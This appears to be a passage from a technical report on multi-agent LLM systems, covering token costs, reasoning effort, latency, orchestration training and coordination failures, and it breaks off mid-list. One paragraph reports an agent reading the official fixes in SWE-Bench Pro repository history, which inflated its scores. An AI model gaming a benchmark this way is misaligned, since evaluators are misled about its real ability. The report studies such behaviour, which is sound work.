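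A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 40 to 76. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

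This task is close to ideal for splitting, because a worker looking up one company's board doesn't need the results for any other company. Even so, the system used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many as single agents, although the two averages may come from different kinds of request. Early versions also wasted some tokens. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of how they created 50 workers for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

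Anthropic charges a fifth as much per token for Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4, so a team that did most of its reading with Sonnet workers could use four times as many tokens for much less than four times the cost.

Anthropic also studied what drives scores on BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for information that is hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

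These results have at least three possible explanations. One is that the extra tokens produced the gain, and a single agent with nearly four times the tokens would have done as well. A second is that the team mattered because a single agent could not have used that many tokens effectively. Anthropic leans towards this view, since it recommends teams for tasks that exceed a single agent's limits. A third is that dividing the work itself helped, because each worker could follow its own line of search without clutter from the others' searches.

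The 80% figure doesn't show whether the team did better because it used more tokens or because of its design. The figure is a correlation, and its size depends on what varied in the runs. If token use differed widely and system design differed little, tokens would explain most of the variance even if design mattered a great deal. The figure also comes from BrowseComp, while the 90.2% gain comes from Anthropic's internal test. On that test, the team differed from the single agent in three ways at once: its token use, its separate contexts and its mix of models. Separating these effects would require testing a single agent with the same token budget as the team, and preferably also a team that used only Opus.

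The second reading also depends on a context limit that has since risen. The system's orchestrator saved its plan to memory because its context was cut off at 200,000 tokens. An agent like the one in the worked example, with 5,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 more per step, would fill that window after 98 steps, having read about 10 million tokens in total. With the one-million-token window of Anthropic's larger current models, it could continue for 498 steps and read about 250 million tokens. That is slightly more cached input than Opus's max-effort teams typically used to build a web app. However, a model may not use all of such a long history well.

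## Long reasoning traces and waiting time

The cost examples so far use 500 output tokens per step, which is enough for a tool call or a short message. A reasoning trace can be much longer than the action that follows it. Users pay for the trace at the output rate and wait while the model generates it, and this happens again for every agent that reasons before each step.

### What traces add to the bill

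Suppose each step of the earlier 60-step job begins with a 1,000-token trace, and the model generates 50 tokens a second. Each trace then takes 20 seconds and costs 2 cents at Opus 5.5's output price.

A trace also adds to the cost of later calls if it stays in the history, which is the default with newer Claude models. A harness can drop the trace after the step or replace it with a short note. A worker's traces normally stay in its own context because the orchestrator receives only its report.

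| Set-up | Traces | Output cost | Extra cost if kept | Time spent on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 60 steps | 60 | $1.20 | $0.64 | 20 min |
| Three workers, 20 steps each | 70 | $1.40 | $0.44 | 10 min |
| Three workers, 40 steps each | 130 | $2.60 | $1.08 | 17 min |

With caching and no reasoning traces, the team with 20-step workers cost 21 cents less than the single agent. If the agents produce traces and the harness drops them, the team's ten extra steps cancel almost all of that saving. If the harness keeps the traces, the team regains its cost advantage, because the single agent rereads its first trace on 59 later calls, while a worker rereads any trace at most 19 times.

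The team saves much more time than money. Its workers generate their traces in parallel, so the user waits for only one worker's 20 and the orchestrator's 10, or 30 of the 70.

### Which agents need to reason

One way to reduce this waiting time is to let only some of the agents reason. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an orchestrator and three workers, which searched the web, ran Python code and read files. All the agents used open models from the Qwen3 family, mostly a small version with eight billion parameters (8B).

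The orchestrator called one worker at a time, and each worker replied in a single model call. At every step, code built a new prompt for the orchestrator from the question, the orchestrator's initial analysis and a brief record of each completed action. The orchestrator's first trace therefore stayed in its context throughout, while later steps added only their records.

The researchers switched reasoning on and off separately for the orchestrator and the workers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five question sets: GAIA (practical questions that need tools), GPQA (graduate-level science), AIME (competition mathematics), MuSiQue (facts spread over several documents) and HLE (expert-level questions in many fields).

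| Who reasons | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Workers | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 10.6 |

When only the orchestrator reasoned, the average number of steps fell from 3.6 to 2.0. The orchestrator made fewer calls to workers, which saved nearly as much time as the traces took, so the average answer came only 0.6 seconds later. When only the workers reasoned, the number of steps hardly changed (3.8), but every call to a worker included a trace, and this added 6.1 seconds.

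The 0.6-second figure depends heavily on HLE, where the team answered about 96% of the questions wrongly with or without reasoning. Orchestrator reasoning saved 6.1 seconds per question on that set, mostly by reaching wrong answers sooner. On the other four sets it added an average of 2.4 seconds, compared with 6.5 for worker reasoning. Orchestrator reasoning still adds less waiting time than worker reasoning, but the difference is smaller than the headline averages suggest.

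The accuracy gains also had more than one cause. On AIME, the reasoning orchestrator stopped calling workers and solved the problems in its own trace. The 35-point gain there shows that reasoning helps with mathematics, but it is weak evidence about how to coordinate workers. GAIA is better evidence because the orchestrator still needed its workers. In one case, the orchestrator without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row until it ran out of steps. With reasoning, it found the line of dialogue it needed with a single web search.

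Reasoning could also do harm, because the orchestrator sometimes answered a question in its trace when it should have looked the answer up, or decided that a source was unavailable without trying to access it.

These workers had very small jobs, such as one search. A coding worker that takes a hundred steps has to plan its own work, so it may benefit from reasoning much as the orchestrator did.

The 8B team was also faster than a single 8B agent that used the tools directly. With no reasoning in either system, the team took 7.9 seconds per question and the single agent 21.8, with similar accuracy. Nearly all of the gap came from GAIA and MuSiQue, which need the most searching. The workers ran one after another, so parallel work can't explain the gap. Żywot and colleagues point to the team's compact prompts and short worker calls. However, the single agent used 10,100 tokens per question and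 the team used between 9,100 and 11,700 in every configuration, so total token use doesn't explain the gap either. The single agent may have generated more of its tokens as output. It also had no equivalent of the team's short records, and might have been just as quick with them.

### Overthinking

Models can also reason more than a task needs. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), which studied reasoning outside agents, found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks, mostly to recheck answers and explore alternatives. In an agent, the waste can spread to later steps.

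In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight current models at different effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. To isolate waste, they looked at tasks that a model had solved at every level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to existing software, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Input accounted for $0.43 of the cost increase, because the model rereads its history more often in a longer run.

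Models used some of the extra steps to check their work. Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost twice as often at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, on the tasks it passed at both settings in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Extra steps also included looking up the answer. SWE-Bench Pro's repositories contained the official fixes in their history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. Its extra-high score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% when the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, so benchmark gains from extra effort can come partly from looking up the answer.

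Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it made 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.6 times as much. As with the orchestrator in the Qwen3 team, a little reasoning saved more than it cost by avoiding steps.

The evidence that high effort makes agents worse is less clear. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. But Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as expected by chance.

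One recommendation is to start at the lowest reasoning effort and retry at the highest only if a check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. Part of the gain probably comes from allowing a second attempt, since the fixed setting allows only one. The method also needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

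*Ares* (2026) describes a finer control, in which a small model reads the history and picks an effort level for each step, for example low to open a known web page and high to navigate a complicated site. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% compared with constant high effort, with little loss of task success.

Another comparison provides weaker evidence of overthinking. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, found that an agent took nearly three times as long to write its final answers on GAIA with one small model as with another, and was no more accurate. However, they capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. The slower model reached the cap on 164 of 165 questions and left 130 answers incomplete, so the cap may have hidden any benefit of longer reasoning.

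Overthinking also makes the user wait longer. Sun and colleagues estimated how long each run spent generating output and valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. By this measure, waiting made up more than 80% of the cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. In the example above, the 20 minutes the single agent spent generating traces would cost the user $11.18, far more than the tokens cost. These figures apply only if the user does nothing else while waiting, which is more plausible for a two-minute run than for an hour-long one.

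### Model time, tool time and framework time

Agents usually spend most of their running time generating text, but the share varies a lot with the task. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that model calls took 60% to 72% of the time on web-search questions and 99.9% on short programming problems, where the only tool ran a few lines of code. *DynAMO* (2026) reports 91% for model calls and orchestration together in an industrial system, although the researchers set the tool delays themselves.

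Larger coding jobs spend more of their time on work outside the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the model accounts for 40% to 45% of the time, tools for 13% to 24%, and starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment it works in, for 31% to 48%. Tests took up the largest part of the time spent running commands. A faster model would not shorten the tool or start-up time. A team whose workers each need a new container may also have to go through start-up several times, though the containers can start in parallel.

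The harness and its user can add delays to each tool call. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that about 253,000 Codex tool calls took 418 hours in total, 78 of them outside the tools' own running time. The typical delay was only 0.13 seconds, but 1% of calls were delayed by 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that many of the long delays were waits for someone to approve a command.

The framework, the code library that connects the agents, usually adds very little waiting time. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) sent the question "What is 2+2?" to the same model through several frameworks and subtracted the model's time from the total. Most of the frameworks added less than 21 milliseconds.

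Agno was slower, adding 365 milliseconds, or 39% of its total time. That share is large only because the question was so easy. With a 20-second reasoning trace, the same delay would be under 2% of the total. Concordia, a framework for social simulations, was the outlier, adding 28.6 seconds. A minimal version of the same design added 14 milliseconds, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation.

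A framework can affect waiting time more through the number of model calls it makes. When the researchers had agents plan a four-day trip, LangGraph made four calls with 138 input tokens in total, while CrewAI made seven calls with 2,677 tokens. Each of CrewAI's specialist agents needed another call to read a tool's result.

### How long a team takes

For a team that plans first and then works in parallel, the waiting time is approximately:

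planning + slowest worker + merging + checking

Each of these includes model, tool and framework time. The sum excludes the faster workers' times because the orchestrator cannot finish merging until the last result arrives.

Suppose a job takes a single agent 60 minutes, and 40 of those can be split evenly among four workers. The other 20 go to planning (8 minutes), merging (7) and checking (5). Each worker needs 10 minutes, so the team finishes in 30. If one worker gets stuck and takes 25 minutes while the other three finish on time, the job takes 45 minutes, and the time saved falls from 30 minutes to 15.

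Adding workers helps less and less. Eight would finish the parallel part in 5 minutes and the job in 25, and no number of workers could bring it below 20. Amdahl's law gives the general limit. If a fraction p of the work can be split among s workers, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is two thirds, so the speedup is 2 with four workers and stays below 3 however many workers are added. The law assumes that splitting the work creates no new work. In a real team, the orchestrator has to write briefs and read reports, so the speedup is usually smaller.

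More workers also make a delay more likely. If each has a 10% chance of getting stuck, independently of the others, a team of four has a 34% chance of at least one delay and a team of 20 has an 88% chance. Running 20 workers at once can slow all of them down if they share a busy server. *JS$^2$* reports that as the number of simultaneous requests grows, the main delay shifts from generating text to waiting in a queue.

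In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. Teams gained most on the tasks with the fewest dependencies, as the law predicts, but still fell short of the law's limit. On the tasks with the most dependencies, teams were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent on average and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

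When the agents chose their own subtasks, fast agents could pick up work that slow ones had not started. The slowest agent in each round then finished a median of 1.4 seconds after the average, compared with 2.6 seconds under fixed assignments. But the median speedup fell to 0.88, so the team was typically slower than a single agent. The agents lost time negotiating and overwrote one another's files.

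Current coding agents also often fail to save time by using workers. When Li and colleagues let Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code create workers, average run time rose in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In the remaining one, runs averaged about 40 minutes with or without workers. Workers could save substantial time when the work split cleanly. In one task, Kimi Code wrote the main algorithm of a text-extraction package itself while eight workers prepared other files and checks, and it finished in 7.8 minutes instead of 12.2.

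### Twenty workers and a deadline

The same formula helps explain Kimi Code's failed attempt to rebuild seqtk, the sequence-data tool, in 40 minutes. Planning took 17.5 minutes, which left 22.5 for the slowest worker to finish and for the results to be merged and checked. The orchestrator was still waiting for its whole batch of 20 workers to finish when time ran out.

Only two of the 20 workers had reported finishing, but five of the others had saved source files for their commands. The submitted program built successfully. But the worker responsible for the seq command, which transforms sequences, had never written its code, so a test that called seq received only the error "unrecognized command".

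The formula gives a better time limit. If merging and checking needed five minutes, the orchestrator had to stop waiting by minute 35. It could then have tested whatever code was there, might have found that seq was missing, and could perhaps have written the command itself. The program might still have been incomplete, since planning had already used 44% of the time.

### Training an orchestrator to finish sooner

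Developers can also train an orchestrator to avoid long waits. Many training methods reward accuracy and low cost, but low cost does not guarantee a quick answer. Every call adds to the cost, while the waiting time depends only on the critical path, the chain of dependent calls that takes longest. Removing a call that runs in parallel with a longer one therefore lowers the cost without shortening the wait.

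Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced an algorithm called LAMaS that aims at the critical path. Its orchestrator is a small neural network that builds a workflow for each question from a library of operators. An operator is a unit of work that may include several model calls and tools. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each training question, the orchestrator picks a set of operators and code runs them. Code records whether the answer was correct (S is 1 or 0), how long it took, and its cost C.
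2. For each operator, code finds the longest path that runs through it and that path's duration, ℓ. For operators on the critical path, ℓ equals the total waiting time.
3. Each operator receives the reward λ_S × S/S₀ − λ_t × ℓ − λ_c × C, where the λ terms are weights and S₀ is a target accuracy. Training makes operators with higher rewards more likely to be picked for similar questions.
4. If average accuracy falls below S₀, code raises λ_S so that correct answers count for more. If accuracy is above S₀, code lowers λ_S, which gives speed more influence.
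5. After this training, code runs complete workflows and works out whether stopping earlier would have earned a higher reward. A second small network, the controller, learns to predict this from the share of operators that have finished, how far their answers agree, and the question.
6. In use, each operator starts as soon as its inputs are ready. Whenever one finishes, the controller decides whether to skip those that have not started yet. A final stage then selects an answer.

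If a 10-second operator and a 4-second operator run in parallel, and a 2-second stage then chooses between their answers, the user waits 12 seconds. Training bases the slower operator's penalty on 12 seconds and the faster one's on 6, which puts more pressure on the operator that causes the delay.

The successor paper, *TAMAS* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), turns the algorithm into a platform that other agent frameworks can use. It reports tests with GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on four sets of short questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LAMaS answered 93.7% correctly in an average of 11.7 seconds. The fastest of three other trained systems scored 93.3% and took 32.3 seconds. Across the four sets, LAMaS took 53% to 68% less time than the fastest other trained system. A single model call was faster, at 5.4 seconds on GSM8K, but scored 87.5%.

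Without the time penalty, the same orchestrator took 15.8 seconds on GSM8K, about half as long as the fastest rival, so much of its lead over the other systems did not come from the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced waiting time by 19% to 41%, depending on the question set. When Shi and colleagues added the whole algorithm to two of the rival systems, waiting time fell by 27% to 39% and accuracy stayed about the same. These reductions are a better guide than the lead over rival systems to what developers could gain by adding LAMaS to an existing system.

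The algorithm would be harder to use for long coding jobs. The controller relies partly on agreement among answers to the same question, but the online shop's two coders write different parts of a program, so there are no answers to compare. The controller also cannot interrupt an operator that is already running, so it would have had nothing left to skip in the seqtk run, where all 20 workers started almost at once.

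## What goes wrong between agents

A single agent can misread a file or write faulty code. A team of agents can make the same mistakes, and it can also fail when each agent does its own part correctly but the parts do not fit together.

### How a handoff loses information

Suppose the online shop's planner opens 20 files, about 60,000 tokens in all, and writes a 1,000-token specification. The planner must choose what to include before either coder has started, so it has to predict what they will need. The coders must look up or guess whatever the specification leaves out, and they will often guess, because nothing in their context shows that anything is missing.

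Say the specification includes the instruction "save the customer's choice and respect it when sending emails". Both coders read the same words and fill in the details differently:

| | Coder A (server) | Coder B (settings page) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the saved setting | `shipping_emails` | `email_opt_out` |
| Value when emails are off | false | true |
| If the setting is missing | Send the email | Show the switch as on |

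Coder A writes the server code that emails customers when their orders ship, and coder B writes the settings page where customers can turn those emails off. Coder A names the setting `shipping_emails`, but coder B names it `email_opt_out`. When a customer turns the emails off, the page saves `email_opt_out` as true. The server looks for `shipping_emails`, doesn't find it and sends the email anyway. Both coders' tests pass, because coder A's tests create the setting under coder A's name and coder B's tests check only that the page saves it under coder B's. A single agent would probably have avoided the mismatch, because its server code would still have been in its context when it wrote the settings page.

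One more line in the specification, giving the setting's name, type and default, would have prevented this, but it is hard to know in advance which line to add. The planner that left out how the email function treats unconfirmed addresses had the same problem, because that detail mattered only because of the code coder A later wrote.

A complete handoff can also go out of date. If the orchestrator renames the setting after coder B has read the specification, coder B will use the old name until it rereads the file. Parakhin compares this to a processor working from an outdated copy of shared memory.

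### Cognition's case against teams

In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan illustrated the argument with two workers building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Mario's world, and the other makes a bird that belongs in a different game.

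A brief contains only part of what the orchestrator has read and done, so Yan recommends giving workers the orchestrator's full history. Even that is not enough when workers run in parallel, because the history can't include decisions they make after they start. Almost every action carries an implicit decision, for example about style, the name of a function or how to treat an unusual case. Yan therefore prefers agents that work in sequence, each with full knowledge of what the previous one did.

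A single agent working through the steps in sequence is slower than a team, and on a long job its history outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history and keep the important details. But that model, like a planner, has to predict which details will matter later. On jobs long enough to need compression, a single agent therefore loses information too, which weakens the case against teams.

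Other developers replied that the argument applies mainly to agents that change things. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* summarises a post from LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, which says that reading is easier to run in parallel than writing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* similarly distinguishes the workers in Claude's Research feature, which have no side effects on a shared environment, from copies of Claude Code, which can make conflicting edits to the same repository. Anthropic wrote in its account of the Research system that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

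Yan largely accepted this, and noted in the interview that the makers of Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, had restricted their subagents to reading. Such workers can't overwrite one another's files, but they can still lose information. The shop's planner never edited a file, yet its summary caused the mismatch. Yan also pointed out that two read-only workers can return contradictory findings, and the orchestrator then has to choose between them without having read what they read.

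In April 2026 Yan revised the advice. Cognition says a narrower class of team now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent makes changes at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists examples from Cognition's products, such as a separate code-review agent and a small, fast model that consults a larger one on difficult points.

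### The MAST taxonomy

Cognition's argument is based on experience and examples. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the first systematic account of how agent teams fail, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built their taxonomy, MAST, by reading traces, the full records of runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

The annotators read over 150 traces from five systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, without a prepared list of failures. They wrote a label for each problem they saw, compared it with their existing labels, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

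Three annotators then checked whether they could apply the labels consistently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the first round, on five traces, kappa was 0.24. Over three rounds and 15 traces, they rewrote, split and merged the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. These annotators had negotiated the definitions with one another, so new annotators might agree less often.

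The researchers labeled more traces with OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77. Parakhin reports that the final version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, with 44.2% of failures in system design and 32.3% in misalignment between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists shares for 13 of the 14 failure modes. These shares fit the totals and leave 12.4% for the remaining mode, not knowing when to stop.

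| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
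| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

Many of these failures don't require a team. A single agent can repeat steps, disobey instructions or act against its own reasoning, and the last of these is the most common failure in the group on misalignment between agents. Only two modes clearly need a second agent: withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 2.7% of the failures. Cemri and colleagues did not label single agents on the same tasks, so MAST cannot show how many failures come from dividing the work.

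Counting errors only in failed runs doesn't show which errors are associated with failure, because successful runs can contain errors too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates among peer agents and found at least one error in 91.2% of those that reached the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Coordination errors appeared in 14% of successful debates and 53% of failed ones.

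MAST also describes systems that were weak by current standards. The six systems in its main comparison used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models and succeeded on between 13.3% and 59.0% of their tasks, though they were not all tested on the same benchmark. *MASLab* (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model to test AgentVerse, a framework in which a model first recruits the team. Between 22% and 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the question set, came from output in the wrong format. Current harnesses can catch such errors in code and have the worker retry, as Claude Code does.

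Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove the failures in MAST, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. They tried improving role descriptions and team structure, which helped somewhat (by 15.6% for ChatDev) but did not make the systems reliable.

### Three coding agents with and without workers

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li et al., October 2026), the study that traced Kimi Code's seqtk run, tested much stronger agents: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (K3). Each agent attempted 354 coding tasks twice, once with the ability to create workers and once without it. Both attempts had the same model, prompt and time limit, but the researchers did not match the number of tokens. The 2,124 runs would have cost $20,780 at standard prices.

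With workers available, Codex solved eight more tasks overall (2.3 percentage points), Kimi Code solved 19 fewer (5.4 points) and Claude Code solved 42 fewer (11.9 points). Both losses were statistically significant, but Codex's gain was not (p = 0.23). Token use rose for all three, to 1.41 times the single-agent level for Claude Code, 2.36 times for Kimi Code and 3.31 times for Codex. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with workers and 7.7 million without.

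The results depended heavily on the kind of task. Each SWE-bench Verified task is to fix one problem in existing software. The other four benchmarks involve longer jobs: translating a package into another programming language (RepoZero), building one from a written description (NL2Repo), rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour (ProgramBench), and making a long series of dependent changes (LoopsBench). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without workers and with workers. The last column shows the change in the share of tests passed, averaged over the three agents.

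| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Tests passed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 | +4.3 |

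Workers hurt most on the short fixes and helped most on LoopsBench, which has the largest programs. The trend is less regular than it looks in the last column. Nearly all of the loss on RepoZero came from Claude Code, whose share of tests passed fell by 23.4 points with workers, while the other two agents barely changed. On ProgramBench, Codex's share rose by 4.8 points with workers, but Claude Code and Kimi Code passed less than 2% of tests with or without them.

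The LoopsBench result is more consistent, since all three agents passed more tests, by 2.9 to 6.0 points. But the sample is small. Claude Code's 14.3-point rise in tasks solved is only four tasks, and Codex's rise is one.

Chance also affects these results, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with workers and nine others only without them, so its total stayed the same. Li and colleagues take the tasks solved only with workers as a sign that workers extend what an agent can do. But the single agent might also have solved some of the tasks it failed if it had run a second time.

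### Where coordination broke down

The researchers read all 1,062 runs in which the agents could create workers and compared each with the same agent's run on the same task without workers. Two annotators labelled each run (kappa 0.77). They found 804 coordination failures across 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns under four main categories.

Conflicts over shared files and other resources were the largest category, with 33.2% of instances. In one case, two Claude Code workers rebuilding a program called clog-cli both used the folder `/tmp/t1` for their test data. One replaced the folder with its own version, and the other kept testing with the wrong data. For Codex, uncoordinated writes to the same or related files made up 62.9% of all instances.

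Poor management of workers after launch accounted for 29.0%. In one RepoZero task, Claude Code sent a worker to find inputs that would break the program's argument handling. The service cut the worker off because of a burst of requests, and the orchestrator neither restarted it nor took over the search. The finished program passed 147 of 148 tests. The seqtk run, in which the orchestrator waited past its deadline, is in the same category.

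Another 28.5% came from dividing the work badly. For example, Claude Code had to rebuild tailspin, a tool that highlights text in log files. While the orchestrator began writing the program, its workers investigated ten areas of the original's behaviour, and further workers criticised the findings. The investigations continued until the deadline, and the orchestrator's code would not build. Kimi Code failed similarly on the same program. It assigned 17 workers to investigate and none to write code, ran out of time while planning the implementation, and passed 0 of 785 tests. Workers could investigate in parallel, but this was no use without enough time to write the program.

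In the remaining 9.3%, context did not reach the agent that needed it. In an NL2Repo task, Kimi Code gave one worker a function that reports file permissions and another worker the tests, without fully describing how the two should fit together. The function returned a number, while the tests checked for text such as "755". Other tests used different inputs from the ones the functions accepted. The first combined test run produced nine failures, which the orchestrator then had to fix. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the shop example, but it occurred in a real program and the tests exposed it.

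The annotators found fewer failures of this last kind than Cognition's argument would suggest. They counted only 23 incomplete briefs, five missing agreements about interfaces and one handoff that lost information. They probably missed some, because an annotator has to know which fact the worker needed to notice that it was omitted, while an overwritten file is visible in a trace. In the shop's case, a trace would show two coders following their specification and passing their tests. Still, current agents seem to lose more work to file conflicts and deadlines than to bad briefs.

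Two patterns tied to the time limit make up 35% of all instances. In 154 instances, the system created so many workers that they used up the available time or resources, and in 128, workers were stopped before they had finished. Longer limits would probably have prevented some of these. Coordination failures did not always spoil the result. In another RepoZero task, Claude Code finished a program that passed all 39 tests, then spent the rest of its time waiting for a worker it no longer needed.

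### How workers helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which the run with workers passed more tests, solved a task the single agent had failed, or finished sooner by at least 20% and at least one minute without passing fewer tests. They found three ways the workers had helped.

Sometimes the workers did separate parts of the job while the orchestrator did the core, which saved Kimi Code more than four minutes on its text-extraction package. But among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without workers, it was at least 20% faster with them in only 46.

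In other runs, agents produced alternative solutions to the same problem. Codex had to rebuild the environment for Halite, a programming game, and both the orchestrator and a worker wrote a version. The orchestrator took the worker's maps and kept its own code for communicating with players. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program did not build and passed none. Part of the gain may come from making two attempts, which a single agent could also do one after the other.

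Workers also supplied facts that corrected the orchestrator. In a LoopsBench security task, a Codex worker found which number the code had to use to recover a secret key from two signatures. The orchestrator was still writing the rest of the program, so it could use the finding. The program written with workers passed every check, while the single agent's program failed.

The researchers chose these pairs because the workers had helped, so the examples show how teams can gain but not how often they do. In every example, the orchestrator received usable results in time to act on them. It also had a way to combine or compare those results, which the two coders in the shop lacked.

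### Separate searches and shared code

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a job whose parts are nearly independent with one whose parts constantly affect one another. Its agents were peers that coordinated through a shared forum, without fixed orchestrator and worker roles. The setup in *Worse Together* (November 2026) is even less like an orchestrator-worker system because its agents serve different users.

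In the independent job, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that searched separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The coordinated group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core folders that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search. Counting only flaws in those folders, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage apparently came from being free to choose where to look. Coordination also did little harm, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't disrupt another agent's search.

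In the interdependent job, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The share merged into the game fell steeply as groups of these older models grew.

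Better models changed this pattern. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they avoided conflicts mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents also worked extensively on one another's files. Merging improved from one generation to the next without a new team structure, which counts partly against the conjecture that better models would not be enough. Assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it, made little difference.

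Even with the code merged, every group produced a game that was hard to understand and did not run at a playable speed.

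## What a separate verifier adds and costs

A verifier can accept faulty work, which then reaches the next agent or the user. It can also reject correct work, so that the coder spends tokens on unnecessary revisions. Problems with checking made up nearly a quarter of the failures in MAST, so adding a verifier does not guarantee that it will catch mistakes.

### The verification loop

Suppose the online shop's two coders have used different names for the setting that turns off shipping emails. A good verification loop would run as follows:

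1. The planner sets the criteria before the coders start. One is that a customer who turns the emails off receives none.
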